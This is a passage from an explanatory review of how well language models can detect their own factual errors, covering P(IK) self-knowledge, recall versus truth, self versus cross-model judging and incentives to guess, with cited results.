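The choice of method matters most in the top row. Suppose a model has learned that gliclazide goes with meals but confidently writes "any time of day" in a long answer. Repeating the prompt will probably produce the same advice, so resampling finds no disagreement. Asking about meals in a separate prompt may bring back the right fact. One result in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* fits this reasoning. When Simhi and colleagues had models abstain at low certainty, the version that measured certainty by sampling left the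 most confident errors in place.

When a model has no relevant knowledge and is uncertain, resampling works better than reasoning or direct questions. Ten invented dates of birth will probably differ, even though the model can't identify the right one. Reasoning has no knowledge to retrieve, and a direct question may only return "Not sure".

A confidently held false belief escapes every family for the same reason. Any score computed without retrieval has the form

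$$s = f(x, \theta),$$

where $x$ is the text in the prompt and $\theta$ stands for the checker's weights. (Sampling adds chance, but no information.) The real world isn't one of the inputs. It can affect the score only through the traces that it left in the weights during training. If those traces make a falsehood as probable as a fact, a direct question returns "True" and new samples repeat the error. The model's reasoning defends it, and its notes on earlier sentences are likely to agree with it.

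A single model can detect an error it has learned only by finding a conflict with something else it has learned. For example, a model might firmly associate gliclazide with "any time of day" but also have learned that a dose without food can lower blood sugar too far. Reasoning could bring those two together. The model will miss an error that fits everything else it has learned about the subject, and a second model will catch that error only if it learned something different.

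### Predicting whether one knows the answer

So far, we have assumed that models are aware of the limits of their knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the probability that they know the answer to a question, called P(IK) for "I know". Predicting P(IK) requires only the question, whereas P(True) also requires a proposed answer.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" added an extra output to a model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The target for each TriviaQA question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. P(IK) therefore requires training, but it can show whether a model contains information about its own limits.

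On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. Without training on other tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on school maths problems and 0.606 on filling in missing words, but it was often poorly calibrated on these tasks. Its predictions also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame to the prompt raised this to 78%.

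P(IK) might reflect only how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, the researchers compared two models of 12 billion parameters with the same design but different training text. Model A alone answered 650 of the test questions correctly, and model B alone answered 826. These are the average predictions:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
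| A's P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher P(IK) predictions for the set of questions it could answer. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher predictions for the same set. Some of the signal is therefore specific to the model, but the advantage is only about six percentage points.

In another experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's knowledge as well as its own. Model B predicted its own knowledge with an AUROC of 0.872, while model A predicted B's with 0.846. Both models predicted A's knowledge with an AUROC of 0.863.

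### Recall is not the same as truth

P(IK) could be detecting whether the subject of a question is familiar. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and are a much weaker sign of whether what it recalls is true.

Barack Obama is an example of a familiar subject. A model has seen his name near "Chicago" many times, so it may wrongly write that he was born there, based on a real association. If the model has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston, it may give "Portland" as her birthplace without any such association.

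The experiments used 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the predicted answer changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

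| Method, with Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probes | 0.58–0.69 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement among five new answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The answer's probability didn't help detect associated errors, and resampling was only a little better than guessing. Training Llama to refuse questions didn't solve the problem either. A version trained to refuse questions that led to associated errors refused only 33% of new questions of that kind, while a version trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that led to those errors.

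Associated errors, which are hard to detect, are more common for well-known people. For the least popular group, measured by Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so about 29% of the errors were associated.

The high scores for unassociated errors are also less impressive than they look, because popularity alone had an AUROC of 0.87 on them. Most of Llama's correct answers were about famous people, and most of its unassociated errors were about obscure ones. Popularity can't separate true claims from false ones when both concern equally obscure people, which may explain why Vazhentsev and colleagues found that sequence probability failed on the rarest subjects.

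Cheang and colleagues measured signals from the moment a model answered and did not test prompts that ask the model to judge an answer, so their study doesn't rule out checks that use such prompts. A model that writes "Chicago" may still have learned that Obama was born in Honolulu, and a new question could bring that out. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers also comes from how the study defines associated errors, which are those that depend on the person's name as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the flow of information from the name, but they also found the same resemblance in other parts of the network.

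P(IK) can work reasonably well even if they are right, because detecting that a subject is unfamiliar is enough to predict many failures. This doesn't help with false claims about familiar subjects.

### Does a model judge itself better than another model would?

A model might have access to information about its own knowledge that is hidden from outside observers. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing this by checking whether a model can describe its own state better than another model can from the same prompt and output. Judging its own answers well isn't enough, because another model might judge them just as well.

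Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had five small models judge one another's answers without any training. The scores are AUROCs.

| Model that wrote the answers | Judged by itself | Average of the other four judges | Judged by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.633 | 0.770 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.823 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.717 | 0.677 | 0.819 |
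| Qwen3-8B | 0.794 | 0.641 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.587 | 0.687 | 0.822 |

The five self-judgements average 0.685 and the 20 judgements of other models average 0.694. The comparison is fair because every model appears equally often as writer and judge in both averages. Qwen3-8B was the best judge for every writer, but it did worst on its own answers, which is in line with what Kadavath and colleagues found about models' own answers.

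Larger models gave a similar result after fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama-3-70B's answers were correct with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. When the models had to predict success from the question alone, Qwen scored 78.2% and Llama 77.6%.

General comparisons like these could hide a small advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's own activations, and others read a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But on about 80% of factual questions, the models were either both right or both wrong, so activations that predict whether Gemma will answer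 correctly also tend to predict whether Llama will.

The researchers therefore looked at the questions on which one model succeeded and the other failed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now gave better predictions for all three main models, but the advantage was small. In a comparison that added a larger Qwen model, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA. A model's own activations gave no advantage in maths. This difference is plausible because any capable model's activations can indicate that a maths problem is difficult, while the facts a model has memorised depend on its own training.

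Together with the two models that Kadavath and colleagues compared, this is decent evidence that models contain a little private information about what they know. It doesn't show that a prompted verdict uses that information, because a trained probe read it from the activations. A better outside judge can also easily be more accurate without that information. Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B as the judge of Llama's answers raised the AUROC by 0.10.

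Studies of models' behaviour in general give mixed evidence on how much models know about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how much a model's explanation of its answer helps other models predict that model's behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This was true of every model family tested, including one that doesn't write out reasoning before answering.

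*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour from records of their past behaviour. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same records. Neither study measured whether models can find their own factual errors, so both are less relevant here than the tests of correctness.

### Why do models guess when they don't know?

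Language models often answer questions that they would do better to decline. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of this in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm uses it to report accuracy and a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model guesses on among those it doesn't answer correctly. The firm's launch announcement (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

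A high rate of wrong guesses doesn't necessarily mean that a model has little awareness of its limits, because the rate depends on both how confident the model is and how much confidence it requires before answering. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, it guesses wrongly 24 times and declines 16 times, so it guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer. If its P(True) is 0.9 for every correct answer and 0.3 for every wrong guess, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The rate is high because the model still answers when its P(True) is only 0.3.

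Incentives can produce this habit. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $k$ points and declining earns nothing, then answering pays whenever the chance of being right exceeds

$$\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. If wrong answers aren't penalised, guessing is worthwhile at any chance of being right. A one-point penalty raises the threshold to 50%, and a nine-point penalty raises it to 90%. Training or instructions that don't penalise wrong answers therefore encourage a model to guess even when its low confidence is accurate.

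A low hallucination rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero without knowing anything about itself. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. A better test would compare a model's confidence on questions it can and can't answer, including the ones it declines.

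How readily a model guesses also affects which errors a detector has to find. A model that guesses freely will make many low-confidence errors, which resampling and probability scores catch best. A model that declines whenever it is unsure will make fewer errors, but most of them will be confident ones. The same detector could therefore have a lower AUROC on the more careful model's answers, even though those answers are more reliable.
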